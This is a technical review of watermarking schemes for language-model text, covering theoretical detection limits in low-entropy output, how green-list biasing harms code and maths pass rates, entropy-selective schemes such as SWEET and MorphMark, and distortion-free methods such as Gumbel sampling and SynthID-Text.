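Allowing some distortion lowers the minimum miss rate. Both papers measure distortion by ε, the total amount of probability that the watermark moves from some answers to others. Huang and colleagues show that, when there are at least 1/α possible answers, the minimum miss rate falls by ε until it reaches zero. He and colleagues give the exact expression for any number of answers:

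minimum miss rate = max(0, Σ (ρ(x) − α)₊ − min(ε, Σ (α − ρ(x))₊))

The subscript + means that negative terms count as zero. The last sum is the total probability that the less likely answers can gain before each reaches α.

In the example of eleven answers, the ten unlikely answers are already at 1 per cent, so moving probability to them from the likely answer does not make any more responses detectable. To increase the detectable share, the model would have to give answers it would otherwise never give. Moving 10 percentage points from the likely answer to ten new ones, at 1 per cent each, would raise the share from 11 to 21 per cent. But if the question has only one correct answer, the new answers are probably wrong.

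A provider may want a watermark to carry a message, such as a model version or a user number, but this makes detection weaker. With M possible messages, the detectable share is at most Σ min(α/M, ρ(x)), because the messages have to share the false positive rate α. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) constructs schemes that reach this bound, which comes from earlier work. With sixteen messages, the share of responses that the detector can read correctly in the example falls from 11 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

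Making a watermark resist editing also weakens detection. According to the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, if the watermark has to survive editing, all the answers that users can edit into the same text share a single allowance of α. If users could turn all eleven answers into one text, at most 1 per cent of responses would be detectable.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a similar argument for long texts. Suppose a model writes a long list in which each item is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing up to half the items, an editor can turn the list into any one of at least half of all possible lists. Either these edits can remove the watermark, or the detector flags a random list at least half the time. Under a cryptographic assumption, the paper's own scheme survives random substitutions of just under half the tokens if a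 fixed share of tokens in a long enough stretch carry one bit (0.69 nats) of entropy each. Earlier schemes with comparable robustness needed entropy that grew with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

### The shortest possible text

For long texts, Huang and colleagues (2023) convert the whole-answer limit into a number of tokens, assuming that tokens are drawn independently from one distribution with entropy h and that both error rates are below 10 per cent. The best distortion-free scheme needs on the order of (1/h) ln(1/h) tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends on the error rates. Their bounds match up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the vocabulary size, and the same rate holds for the best detector that doesn't know the model.

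The schemes used for comparison need on the order of 1/h² tokens, where h is the entropy per token, rather than (1/h) ln(1/h). The gap widens as text becomes more predictable. Leaving constants aside, (1/h) ln(1/h) is 51 and 1/h² is 319 at the entropy of a 99:1 choice, while at 0.01 nats they are 461 and 10,000.

The extra logarithm comes from waiting for unlikely tokens. If the model picks the likely token at every step of the 99:1 text, it produces the single most probable text. A person could also write that text, so the detector can almost never flag it. The model produces it with probability 0.99^T, where T is the number of tokens. This probability falls to about 1 per cent at T = 458, so a scheme that misses no more than about 1 per cent of such texts needs at least that many tokens. More generally, if the unlikely token has a small probability β, the wait is about 1/β tokens. The entropy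 per token, h, is roughly β ln(1/β), so 1/β is roughly (1/h) ln(1/h).

For comparison with the earlier figures, this limit can be calculated at the false positive rate for z = 4. Half the texts could then be detectable at 14 tokens for 50:50 choices and at 166 tokens for 99:1 choices. The 50:50 figure follows because fourteen fair choices produce 16,384 equally likely texts. In the 99:1 case, a 166-token text with two or more unlikely tokens has a probability below α and can always be detectable, and about half of all texts have at least two. The 99:1 text is 12 times as long as the 50:50 text, close to the 12.4-fold difference in entropy.

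### A ceiling on the signal from each token

Practical detectors add up a score for each token, which is more restrictive than comparing whole texts. Chen and colleagues prove a ceiling for distortion-free watermarks of this kind. If P(x) is the probability of token x, the average signal per token, in standard deviations, is at most

Σₓ √(P(x) − P(x)²)

The theorem assumes a z-test in which every token's score has the same average and variance over the possible keys. For each key, the watermark gives a token a probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities must average P(x) over the keys for the watermark to be distortion-free. Their standard deviation is therefore at most √(P(x) − P(x)²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a score with a standard deviation of 1 can gain at most this much from the token. Adding these maximum gains for all tokens gives the ceiling.

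After n tokens, the average z-score is at most √n for the fair choice and 0.199√n for the 99:1 choice, so it cannot reach 4 before 16 tokens in the first case and about 400 in the second. Reaching these limits would require a score that follows each token's keyed probability exactly, and the detector normally doesn't know these probabilities. The table compares the lengths for the example.

| Watermark or limit | Tokens at 50:50 | Tokens at 99:1 | Ratio |
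|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, γ = 0.5, δ = 2 | 110 | 13,800 | 125 |
| Gumbel | 64 | 6,900 | 107 |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir, one digit per choice | 33 | 5,100 | 153 |
| Ceiling for distortion-free token scores | 16 | 404 | 25 |
| Limit for any distortion-free scheme | 14 | 166 | 12 |

The existing schemes need up to about eight times as many tokens as the limit at 50:50, and 30 to 80 times as many at 99:1. Most of the potential improvement is therefore in predictable text.

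Lattimore attributes much of this gap to the shape of the scoring function. When an unlikely token appears in watermarked text, its keyed number u is usually very close to 1, which is strong evidence of the watermark. But −ln(1 − u) grows slowly as u approaches 1, so a token with a probability of 1 per cent scores only 5.2 on average, compared with 1 in unwatermarked text. Lattimore proves that a detector that simply adds up scores like this one, which rarely take very large values, needs on the order of 1/h² tokens. Replacing the score with 1/√(1 − u), with a cap on the largest values, raises the unlikely token's average to nearly 18 before the cap, compared with 2 in unwatermarked text. The length needed for a two-way choice then grows roughly as 1/β, like the ceiling. In brief tests, the new detector did better on artificial examples like this one but slightly worse on real language.

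Detection may be harder in real text because its entropy is unevenly distributed. Suppose a small share β of tokens are fair choices and the rest are certain, as in the code file. Lattimore's detector then needs on the order of 1/β² tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that this is unavoidable for distortion-free schemes that watermark one token at a time, if the detector cannot identify which positions were uncertain. The bound assumes that the distribution at each position is drawn independently and that no token is favoured in advance. The faster rate from 2023 is consistent with this bound because it applies when every position has the same distribution and a scheme can watermark the whole text at once. A classifier that identifies the near-certain positions would reduce the required length to about 1/β tokens.

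The two-way choice is a pessimistic example. Tsur and colleagues found that, for a given top-token probability of at least one half, detection is hardest when one other token has all the remaining probability. If the remaining 1 per cent is spread equally over a hundred tokens, the Gumbel watermark needs about 1,800 tokens instead of 6,900.

### Token counts measured in 2023

An early comparison shows the same pattern in generated text. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported how many tokens five schemes needed for detection on MarkMyWords, a watermarking benchmark, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

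| Scheme | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 65 | 63 | 77 | 136 |
| Gumbel | impossible | 890 | 190 | 93 |
| Inverse transform | impossible | over half missed | 434 | 222 |
| Christ, Gunn and Zamir | impossible | over half missed | over half missed | 386 |
| Huang and colleagues' optimal scheme | impossible | 60.5 | 24 | 15 |

Inverse transform, another distortion-free scheme, uses a keyed number to pick a position in a shuffled list of tokens. Detecting the Gumbel watermark took almost ten times as many tokens at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1. At a temperature of 0, the model's output is fixed, so no distortion-free scheme can work.

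The green list, by contrast, needed fewer tokens for detection at low temperatures. It can work without randomness because it changes the probabilities. If the software adds the bonus before applying the temperature, a temperature of 0.3 also raises a bonus of 2 to about 6.7, which would explain why the signal grew.

The comparison favours the optimal scheme because its detector had access to the model and did not have to handle edited text, while the other four detectors work without the model and tolerate some editing. A false positive rate of 2 per cent is also lenient, since it corresponds to a z-score threshold of only about 2.05. Raising the threshold to 4 would nearly quadruple the counts for the four practical schemes under the square rule.

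## How biased watermarks damage near-certain text

Tilting makes some unlikely tokens more likely, and where the next token is nearly certain, an unlikely token is often a mistake. As Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected, the soft green list rarely changes the token chosen at any one of these positions. But a long text can have many such positions, and the small increases in the probability of a mistake add up.

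### From one token to 300

The strict version of the watermark, which bans red tokens, fails within a few near-certain tokens. If half the vocabulary is red, the watermark bans "Obama" after "Barack" for half of all keys. If a passage has ten positions where only one token is acceptable, all ten of those tokens are green for about one key in 1,024. With any other key, the model has to write at least one wrong token.

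The soft version does less harm. Take the 99:1 choice again, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and suppose that the unlikely token is wrong. The bonus multiplies a green token's weight by e², or 7.39. If the wrong token is green and the right one is red, the wrong token's probability becomes

0.01 × 7.39 / (0.01 × 7.39 + 0.99) = 6.9 per cent

With the colours reversed, it falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 7.39), or 0.14 per cent. If both tokens have the same colour, it stays at 1 per cent. The first two cases each occur a quarter of the time and the third occurs half the time, so the average is

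0.25 × 6.9 + 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3 per cent

The wrong token can gain nearly 6 percentage points in one colouring but lose at most 1 in the other, so the bonus makes errors more likely on average. When the chance of an error is small, the bonus multiplies it on average by about (e^δ + e^−δ + 2)/4. This factor is 1.3 for δ = 1, 2.4 for δ = 2 and 5.5 for δ = 3, and it is about the same when many wrong tokens share that chance.

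If a program has 300 tokens, any wrong token breaks it, and the model gives the right token a probability of 99.9 per cent at every position, 74 per cent of its programs are correct. A bonus of 2 raises the average error rate from 0.10 to 0.24 per cent per token, which lowers the share of correct programs to 49 per cent. A bonus of 3 lowers it to about 19 per cent. Real code is less likely to break, since many unlikely tokens are just another valid way to write the same thing.

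The same arithmetic applies to names and dates, but a compiler can't catch these mistakes. If an article states twenty facts and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent each time, the chance of at least one error is 18 per cent without the watermark and 37 per cent with it.

These averages cover many keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `import numpy as`, after which `np` is almost certain. If the colours depend only on the preceding token, `np` after `as` is always green or always red under a given key. If it is red, every user who asks for this line faces the higher error rate.

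Greedy decoding changes where the damage falls. When the most probable token is red, a green token replaces it only if the red token is less than e^δ times as probable. With δ = 2 and a choice between one red and one green token, this happens whenever the red token's probability is below 88 per cent.

### Pass rates in code and mathematics

The damage is clearest in code and mathematics, because software can check the answers. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, 74.4 per cent of programs passed under the ordinary green list, and 82.3 per cent passed under the paper's own scheme, which biases only the more uncertain tokens. The paper reports no pass rate without a watermark, but unless its scheme improved the model, the ordinary green list lowered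 the pass rate by at least 7.9 percentage points.

The gap was smaller on the other tasks. It was 3 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (68.6 against 71.6 per cent), and about 1 point on MBPP, a set of 500 basic Python problems (50.5 against 51.6 per cent). The ordinary green list was also hard to detect in these texts. Even at a false positive rate just under 5 per cent, about 1,500 times the rate for z = 4, its detector caught 21 per cent of the answers on HumanEval, 10 per cent on MBPP and 55 per cent on MATH-500.

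Gu and colleagues report results with and without a watermark for StarCoder, an older open code model with 15.5 billion parameters. Without a watermark, it solved 33.4 per cent of HumanEval problems and 37.8 per cent of MBPP problems. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the pass rates fell to 29.5 and 29.3 per cent. With a stronger watermark (γ = 0.25 and δ = 3), they fell to 25.3 and 24.2 per cent, which is about a quarter fewer HumanEval problems and more than a third fewer MBPP problems than without a watermark.

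The damage is greater for some kinds of code. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) strengthened the green-list watermark until a randomly chosen watermarked program had a higher detection score than a randomly chosen human one at least 90 per cent of the time. StarCoder's pass rate fell from 26.3 to 8.6 per cent on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and from 31.5 to 9.5 per cent on a Java version of HumanEval. In one HumanEval example, the model's top choice after `return` was `sum`, which was also in the reference solution. The watermark had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

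The same bias does much less damage to ordinary prose. In *MorphMark* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a green list with a bonus of only 1.25 raised the perplexity of web text from 10.5 to 11.5, or about 10 per cent. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. The detector caught 99 per cent of these texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On HumanEval, with a different model, the same bonus cut the pass rate from 25.0 to 20.7 per cent.

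### SWEET: bias only the uncertain tokens

If the harm comes from biasing near-certain tokens, the simplest remedy is to leave those tokens unbiased. Lee and colleagues do this with SWEET (Selective WatErmarking via Entropy Thresholding), which applies the watermark only where the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

1. It runs the model and computes the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution.
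2. If the entropy is at or below a threshold τ (tau), it samples the token from the unchanged distribution.
3. If the entropy is above τ, it applies the green-list watermark as usual.

The detector also needs the model, which it runs on the finished text to recompute the entropy at every position. It ignores positions at or below τ and computes the ordinary z-score from the remaining tokens.

Skipping nearly certain tokens therefore protects the text and removes noise from the score. Suppose the code file from the earlier sections, with fifty variable names and 950 nearly certain tokens, is watermarked using a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The names contribute about 18 extra green tokens, and the other 950 tokens contribute about 2. The average z-score over the whole file is only 1.3. If SWEET marks and counts only the names, the average rises to 5.0.

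In the tests, SWEET usually preserved more working code for a given level of detection. The table shows the best detection rates Lee and colleagues found with StarCoder at a false positive rate below 5 per cent, when they allowed the pass rate to fall by about a tenth.

| Benchmark | Passed, no watermark | Green list: passed | Green list: detected | SWEET: passed | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
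| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET detected at least twice as many programs as the green list on every benchmark. In the Java test, the two watermarks had almost the same detection rate, 87 to 88 per cent, but 22.6 per cent of SWEET's programs passed, compared with 9.5 per cent of the green list's.

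The comparison favored SWEET somewhat, because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results, from 15 combinations for the green list and 60 for SWEET, which has an additional threshold to adjust. But this advantage doesn't account for the difference, because SWEET offered a better trade-off than the green list on the three Python benchmarks at each of the four thresholds they tried.

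### Invisible Entropy: a small model to guess the entropy

SWEET's detector has to run the original model, so it loses one of the main advantages of the green list. Outsiders can check a text themselves only if the provider shares the model. Gu and colleagues replace the model with a much smaller predictor.

Their software converts the text so far into the vocabulary of a small embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict whether the entropy of the next token is above or below the threshold. The exact entropy proved much harder to predict. The researchers trained the network on nearly 30,000 text prefixes from MBPP, with correct labels from StarCoder. Together, the embedding model and network have 130 million parameters, less than 1 per cent of StarCoder's size.

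A second component chooses a threshold for each answer. It starts with a high threshold, for example 1.5, and lowers it in steps of 0.3. It stops when a step increases the share of marked tokens but reduces the number of green tokens, and then keeps the previous threshold. In the paper's worked example, the model writes a different program at each threshold, so the search also requires generating the answer several times.

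On HumanEval, Invisible Entropy had a pass rate of 29.4 per cent and a detection rate of 78.7 per cent, at a false positive rate below 5 per cent. SWEET had a pass rate of 30.1 per cent and a detection rate of 78.9 per cent. On MBPP, the pass rate was 30.1 per cent for Invisible Entropy and 32.2 per cent for SWEET, and both detected about 53 per cent. Invisible Entropy's small predictor nearly matched the full model used by SWEET. However, the figures for SWEET are averages over several thresholds, while those for Invisible Entropy come from its best setting among those that lowered the pass rate by no more than about a fifth.

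The saving in time was much smaller than the saving in size. The HumanEval evaluation took about 100 seconds with Invisible Entropy, 111 seconds with SWEET and 56 seconds with the ordinary green list.

The predictor was right for 81 to 87 per cent of tokens on MBPP test problems, depending on the threshold, but only 67 to 76 per cent on HumanEval, which it had not seen in training. Detection still worked on HumanEval, probably because the generator and detector use the same predictor and make the same mistakes. Using the predictor for both generation and detection worked better than using it only for detection. An error can still damage the text, because the software may bias a near-certain token that the predictor has labelled uncertain.

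### CATMARK: thresholds that follow the context

A fixed threshold suits some texts better than others. When Zhang and colleagues raised SWEET's threshold from 0.6 to 1.2, the HumanEval pass rate rose from 81.1 to 82.3 per cent, but detection fell from 67.7 to 43.9 per cent. On MATH-500, the same change lowered detection from 96.6 to 79.8 per cent and the pass rate from 70.0 to 69.4 per cent.

CATMARK sets its thresholds during generation. At each position, it compares the next-token distribution with the typical distributions of the groups it has formed so far, such as one for code and another for comments. It assigns the position to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. The group's threshold is the value below which a fraction e^−μ of its recorded entropies fall, where μ is their mean. In a group with a mean entropy of 0.1 nats, only about the top 10 per cent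 of positions by entropy receive the bias, compared with about 63 per cent in a group with a mean of 1 nat.

On HumanEval, CATMARK had the same 82.3 per cent pass rate as SWEET at its higher threshold, but its detection rate was nearly twice as high, at 82.9 per cent. On MBPP, its pass rate was 51.6 per cent and its detection rate was 67.2 per cent. Much of the gain in detection comes from giving more weight to uncertain tokens when scoring. The EWD detector uses similar weights with the ordinary green list, and its detection rate on HumanEval was 81.7 per cent. CATMARK's clearer benefit is a pass rate nearly 8 points higher than EWD's at a similar detection rate.

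Small differences in this study mean little. The paper reports two pass rates for CATMARK on MBPP under the same settings, and the second, 50.7 per cent, is nearly 1 point below the first. The five watermarks in the main comparison were all within 1.1 points of each other on that benchmark.

The grouping also has two weaknesses. CATMARK biases the first five tokens in every new group, however certain they are, because it has too little history to set a threshold. The detector cannot recover the groups, so it computes one threshold for the entire text. In a document that mixes code with prose, the detector may ignore some biased tokens and count some that CATMARK did not bias.

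### MorphMark: a bias that shrinks when green tokens are unlikely

MorphMark adjusts the strength of the bias instead of switching it on and off. Let P be the total probability of all green tokens before any bias. Wang and colleagues move a fraction r of the red tokens' probability to the green ones, so that the green total becomes

P + r(1 − P)

In the simplest version, r is practically zero when P is 0.15 or less. Above that, r equals 1.55P, up to a maximum just below 1. The bias is therefore weak when the model strongly prefers red tokens, the case in which the ordinary green list causes most of its errors.

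When a green and a red token are equally likely, this rule gives the green one a probability of 88.8 per cent, almost the same as a bonus of 2 does. In the 99:1 choice, if only the wrong token is green, P is 0.01 and the probabilities don't change. If only the right token is green, r is almost 1 and the wrong token's probability falls almost to zero. Averaged over colourings, this rule lowers the wrong token's probability from 1 to 0.75 per cent, whereas the green list raises it to 2.3 per cent.

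MorphMark's smaller distortion also weakens the signal. It raises the green share in the 99:1 text by only 0.25 percentage points, about a seventh of the green list's increase, so detection would take nearly fifty times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little effect in extremely low-entropy text. They argue that such text is uncommon because code usually comes with comments and explanations, and because P varied widely on the four benchmarks they checked. That may not hold for reasoning models. In the Qwen3-8B measurements described earlier, half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and at such positions P is nearly always close to 0 or 1.

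StarCoder2-3B solved 25.0 per cent of HumanEval problems without a watermark. The table shows its results at a false positive rate of 1 per cent with a version of MorphMark in which r grows faster with P.

| Watermark | Passed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Green list with the EWD detector | 20.7% | 85.4% |
| MorphMark | 23.8% | 87.8% |
| MorphMark with the EWD detector | 23.8% | 92.1% |

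The pass rates correspond to 31, 34 and 39 solved problems out of 164, compared with 41 without a watermark, so the differences are smaller than they look. SWEET also did slightly worse than a green list that biases every token. Its design should produce the opposite result, which suggests a good deal of chance variation. A later table in the same paper lists SWEET's detection rate as 70.7 per cent, 10 points lower. MorphMark's arithmetic is a better reason than this single test to expect less damage.

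MorphMark's basic detector needs neither the model nor an entropy estimate. It counts green tokens in the usual way, so it includes the near-certain tokens, which add noise.

### What selective biasing leaves unsolved

Leaving tokens unmarked helps only if enough marked ones remain. In the code file, a threshold that excluded half of the fifty names would lower the average z-score from 5.0 to 3.5. Lee and colleagues found in their tests that detection improved as they raised the threshold from zero, then declined. Their theorem guarantees a better lower bound on the z-score only if the skipped tokens are not too large a share of the text.

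The tokens that remain are also easy to edit. Lee and colleagues found that variable names and similar tokens made up 26 per cent of the marked tokens at the lowest threshold they examined and 63 per cent at the highest. When they renamed every variable in programs from MBPP, the chance that a watermarked program scored higher than a human-written one fell to about 80 per cent. SWEET still did better than the green list under this attack.

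The entropy of each token depends on the prompt, which a detector usually doesn't have. For example, `sum` may be nearly certain after a request to add up a list but much less certain without it. Lee and colleagues put five generic openings, such as `def solution(*args):`, before the code and averaged the resulting z-scores. Detection became weaker but still beat the green list. They also found that they could use Llama 2 7B in place of Llama 2 13B with little loss, and suggested that this worked because the two models were trained on the same data. Gu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used smaller StarCoder models to identify the uncertain tokens in ordinary green-list text. The detection rate on HumanEval was 72.2 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter model and 61.5 per cent with a 1-billion-parameter one.

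An entropy threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. Lee and colleagues used thresholds between 0.3 and 1.2 nats for StarCoder, but had to search between 0.01 and 0.2 for a version trained to follow instructions, because its entropy was much lower. They suggest calibrating the threshold by running the model once over a large collection of existing code. For StarCoder, this suggested a threshold of 0.82 to 0.87 nats, within the range that had worked well in their tests. The calibration still has to be repeated for each model and perhaps for each kind of text. Invisible Entropy and CATMARK try to automate it.

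Even a well-chosen entropy threshold cannot separate harmless choices from dangerous ones. With a threshold of 0.6, SWEET biases an even choice between two variable names, where either name works. It also biases the lopsided choice from earlier, in which one token has 90 per cent of the probability and forty others share the rest, because its entropy is almost the same. If only the most likely token is correct in the lopsided choice, a bonus of 2 raises the average chance of an error from 10 to about 19 per cent.

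Two newer schemes also use the structure of the code. *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2025) uses syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together, to find components that the model can replace. It then biases the choice of tokens there. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, report that their watermark keeps programs correct and can be detected in Python, C++ and Java.

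All the schemes in this section except the unbiased comparisons still change the model's probabilities wherever they mark a token. Sander and colleagues point out that MorphMark reduces this distortion without removing it. When Lee and colleagues held SWEET and the green list to the same minimum level of detection on DS-1000, SWEET lowered StarCoder's pass rate from 26.3 per cent to 18.8 per cent, and the green list lowered it to 8.6 per cent.

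## What "distortion-free" guarantees and what it does not

Distortion-free watermarks leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace the random draw that picks each token with one determined by a key. Wrong tokens therefore become no more common when averaged over keys, which removes the main cause of the damage to code and mathematics. These methods don't make the watermark easier to detect in near-certain text, and an average over keys can hide effects that appear when a provider uses only one key.

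### The Gumbel watermark on two tokens

Let R be the keyed number that the Gumbel watermark gives each candidate token (u in the earlier calculations), and let p be the candidate's probability. The software writes the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a high power shrinks it, so an unlikely token needs an R very close to 1 to win. When two tokens are equally likely, both exponents are 2 and the token with the higher R wins. When their probabilities are 99% and 1%, the exponents are about 1.01 and 100. If the likely token has an R of 0.5, the unlikely one wins only if its R is above 0.993.

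The rule preserves the probabilities exactly. Call the tokens A and B, with probabilities p and 1 − p. A wins when B's number is below r^((1−p)/p), where r is A's number. B's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so for a given r the chance of this is r^((1−p)/p) itself. Averaging over all values of r gives

∫₀¹ r^((1−p)/p) dr = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p) = p

The same holds for a whole vocabulary. The quantity −ln(R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p, and the token with the shortest wait is chosen. Since the rates add up to 1, each token's chance of having the shortest wait is its own p.

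The detector's total score is

S = Σ −ln(1 − R)

In unwatermarked text, S follows a gamma distribution that depends only on the number of tokens, T, so the detector can compute an exact p-value without the normal approximation. Sander and colleagues restate a bound by Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner on how far the watermark raises the expected total:

E[S] ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) × Σ −pₜ ln pₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of the token that the model wrote at step t, and the constant is about 0.645. Sander and colleagues call the last sum the entropy of the text, but Shannon entropy sums −p ln p over all the candidates at each step, not only the chosen one. The inequality still holds if −ln pₜ replaces −pₜ ln pₜ, and the expected value of −ln pₜ is the Shannon entropy, so the expected gain per token is at least 0.645 times the entropy. The gain is zero when the token is certain. For the 99:1 choice,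 the bound is 0.036 and the exact gain is 0.048, while for the fair choice they are 0.447 and 0.5.

### Inverse-transform sampling and the SynthID-Text tournament

Inverse-transform sampling divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a keyed number u. A token with probability p is therefore picked with probability p, which makes the method distortion-free. The watermark that Kuditipudi, Thickstun, Hashimoto and Liang built on this method in 2023 also uses the key to shuffle the order of the tokens. Without the token probabilities, the detector can still check whether high values of u tend to go with tokens late in the shuffled order. When one token has a probability of 99 per cent, almost any value of u picks it, so this correlation nearly disappears.

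Their scheme takes its keyed numbers from a long list, one entry for each position in the text, instead of hashing the preceding tokens. Inserting or deleting a word shifts all the later positions, so the detector has to search for the best alignment between the text and the list.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

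1. The software hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed.
2. From the seed, it gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each of m layers.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value for the current layer goes through. A coin toss settles ties.
5. The winners form new pairs for the next layer, until one candidate remains.

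The detector averages the zeros and ones of the written tokens over all layers. The average is close to 0.5 in unwatermarked text and higher in watermarked text.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, which would take more than a billion draws per token if the software held the tournament literally. It can instead compute the effect of each layer on the probabilities. One layer changes a token's probability from p to

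p × (1 + g − G)

where g is the token's own 0 or 1 and G is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. Over many keys, g and G both average one half, so p stays the same on average. In the 99:1 choice, one layer sets the unlikely token's probability to 1.99 per cent for a quarter of keys, to 0.01 per cent for another quarter, and leaves it at 1 per cent for the remaining half. The average is exactly 1 per cent, whereas a green list with a bonus of 2 raised it to 2.3 per cent.

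This balance requires two candidates in each match. With three, the unlikely token's average rises to 1.24 per cent. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate, distortionary setting for providers who want a stronger signal.

A match can add to the signal only if its candidates are different tokens. In the first round, the candidates differ half the time in the fair choice and 2 per cent of the time in the 99:1 choice. Each layer also uses up some of the entropy, so later layers add less. Dathathri and colleagues say that the tournament is less effective at low entropy, and that it cannot pick higher-scoring tokens if the model almost always gives the same response.

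### Four meanings of "unchanged"

Watermarking papers had used "distortion-free" and similar terms for several different properties, so Dathathri and colleagues defined these properties in order of strength. The table adds a fourth property, which concerns the key a provider actually uses.

| Guarantee | What stays the same | Gumbel, one key | SynthID-Text, usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | Each next-token probability, averaged over keys | Yes | Yes |
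| Per response | The probability of each whole response, averaged over keys | Only if no context repeats | Yes |
| Across queries | The probability of each set of responses, averaged over keys | No | No |
| For one fixed key | The probabilities under that key | No | No |

The difference is easy to notice across repeated queries. With a fixed key, the Gumbel rule is deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same text. A user who asks twice for a made-up coin flip gets the same result both times, even though heads and tails are equally likely over many keys. SynthID-Text still draws its candidate tokens at random, so its responses can vary, but two responses to the same prompt are more alike than they would be without the watermark.

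A long-lived key can cause trouble here too, as it did with the green list. Suppose the model gives `np` a probability of 99.9 per cent after `import numpy as`. Without a watermark, one user in a thousand gets a wrong token. With the Gumbel watermark and a three-token context, 999 keys in a thousand give every user `np`, and one gives every user the wrong token. The average error rate across keys is the same, but the errors fall on the same line for all users. Every key will produce such an error in about one in a thousand contexts like this one.

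If every key left the probabilities exactly as they were, there would be no watermark. *SIMPLEMARK* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for watermarks that carry a message. If a token has the same distribution whatever the message and the key, it is statistically independent of both, so the text contains no information about the message. The same argument applies to detecting whether a text is watermarked. A detector that flags 1 per cent of the model's unwatermarked texts would also flag exactly 1 per cent of its watermarked ones.

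The signal therefore consists of the changes each key makes to the token probabilities. In a fair choice between two tokens, the Gumbel watermark moves 50 percentage points of probability to the selected token under any key. In a 99:1 choice, it moves 1 point under 99% of keys and 99 points under the other 1%, for an average of about 2. Near-certain tokens give the detector little signal because most keys barely change their probabilities.

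Kim and colleagues conclude that embedding a message requires distortion, and they let the provider limit it. At each step, their scheme moves up to a fixed amount of probability to a target token chosen by the message and the key. The limit holds for every key, but a shift within it can still do harm where the model is nearly certain. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, the candidates are the 53 most probable tokens, and the top one has a probability of 99 per cent. The target is then nearly always one of the unlikely tokens, and the chance of not writing the top token rises from 1 to almost 6 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest capping the factor by which a target's probability can grow, which would make this increase smaller.

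### When the same context comes round again

The per-response guarantee fails if the last few tokens repeat. The Gumbel watermark computes its numbers from those tokens, so the same tokens produce the same numbers and, if the probabilities are also the same, the same choice.

Suppose the watermark hashes the previous three tokens, and the report of 200 made-up coin flips is written as a list of H and T separated by commas. Before nearly every letter, those tokens are a comma, the previous letter and another comma, so there are only two contexts. Each key therefore fixes which letter follows an H and which follows a T, and within a few flips the list becomes all heads, all tails or a strict alternation. Each flip is still fair when averaged over keys, but 200 heads in a row, which should have a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰, comes up for about one key in eight.

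SynthID-Text prevents this with repeated-context masking, which applies the watermark the first time a context appears in a response and uses ordinary random sampling after that. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this restores the per-response guarantee.

Masking makes the coin flips fair again but does not recover the signal. The watermark influences at most four of the 200 letters: the first two, which have contexts of their own, and one letter after each of the two repeating contexts. The list has 139 nats of entropy, and the watermark uses less than 3. A scheme like that of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which has a keyed number for every position, could use all 139. Code and tables also repeat short sequences of tokens, so a watermark that hashes a short context may produce an even weaker signal there than the entropy suggests.

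The software can also keep the list of used contexts across several responses. If the list covers the last K responses, any K consecutive responses have the same joint probability as they would without a watermark. Dathathri and colleagues mostly set K to 1, because longer histories weaken detection and take more computation. If the software never cleared the list, common phrases would soon be on it and would carry no watermark in later responses.

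### TextSeal's second key

TextSeal, Meta's version of the Gumbel watermark, restores some randomness by using two secret keys. At each position, it picks the second key with a probability of 10 per cent and the first key otherwise. A repeated prompt can then lead to different texts, and a loop can end at any point where the two keys favour different tokens. With masking, TextSeal can also watermark two choices per context, using one key the first time the context appears, the other key the second time, and ordinary sampling after that.

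The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it scores each token under both and adds the scores with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This lowers the z-score by about a tenth, and the text must be 22 per cent longer than with a single key to reach the same confidence. If the software used both keys equally often, the text would vary more but would have to be twice as long.

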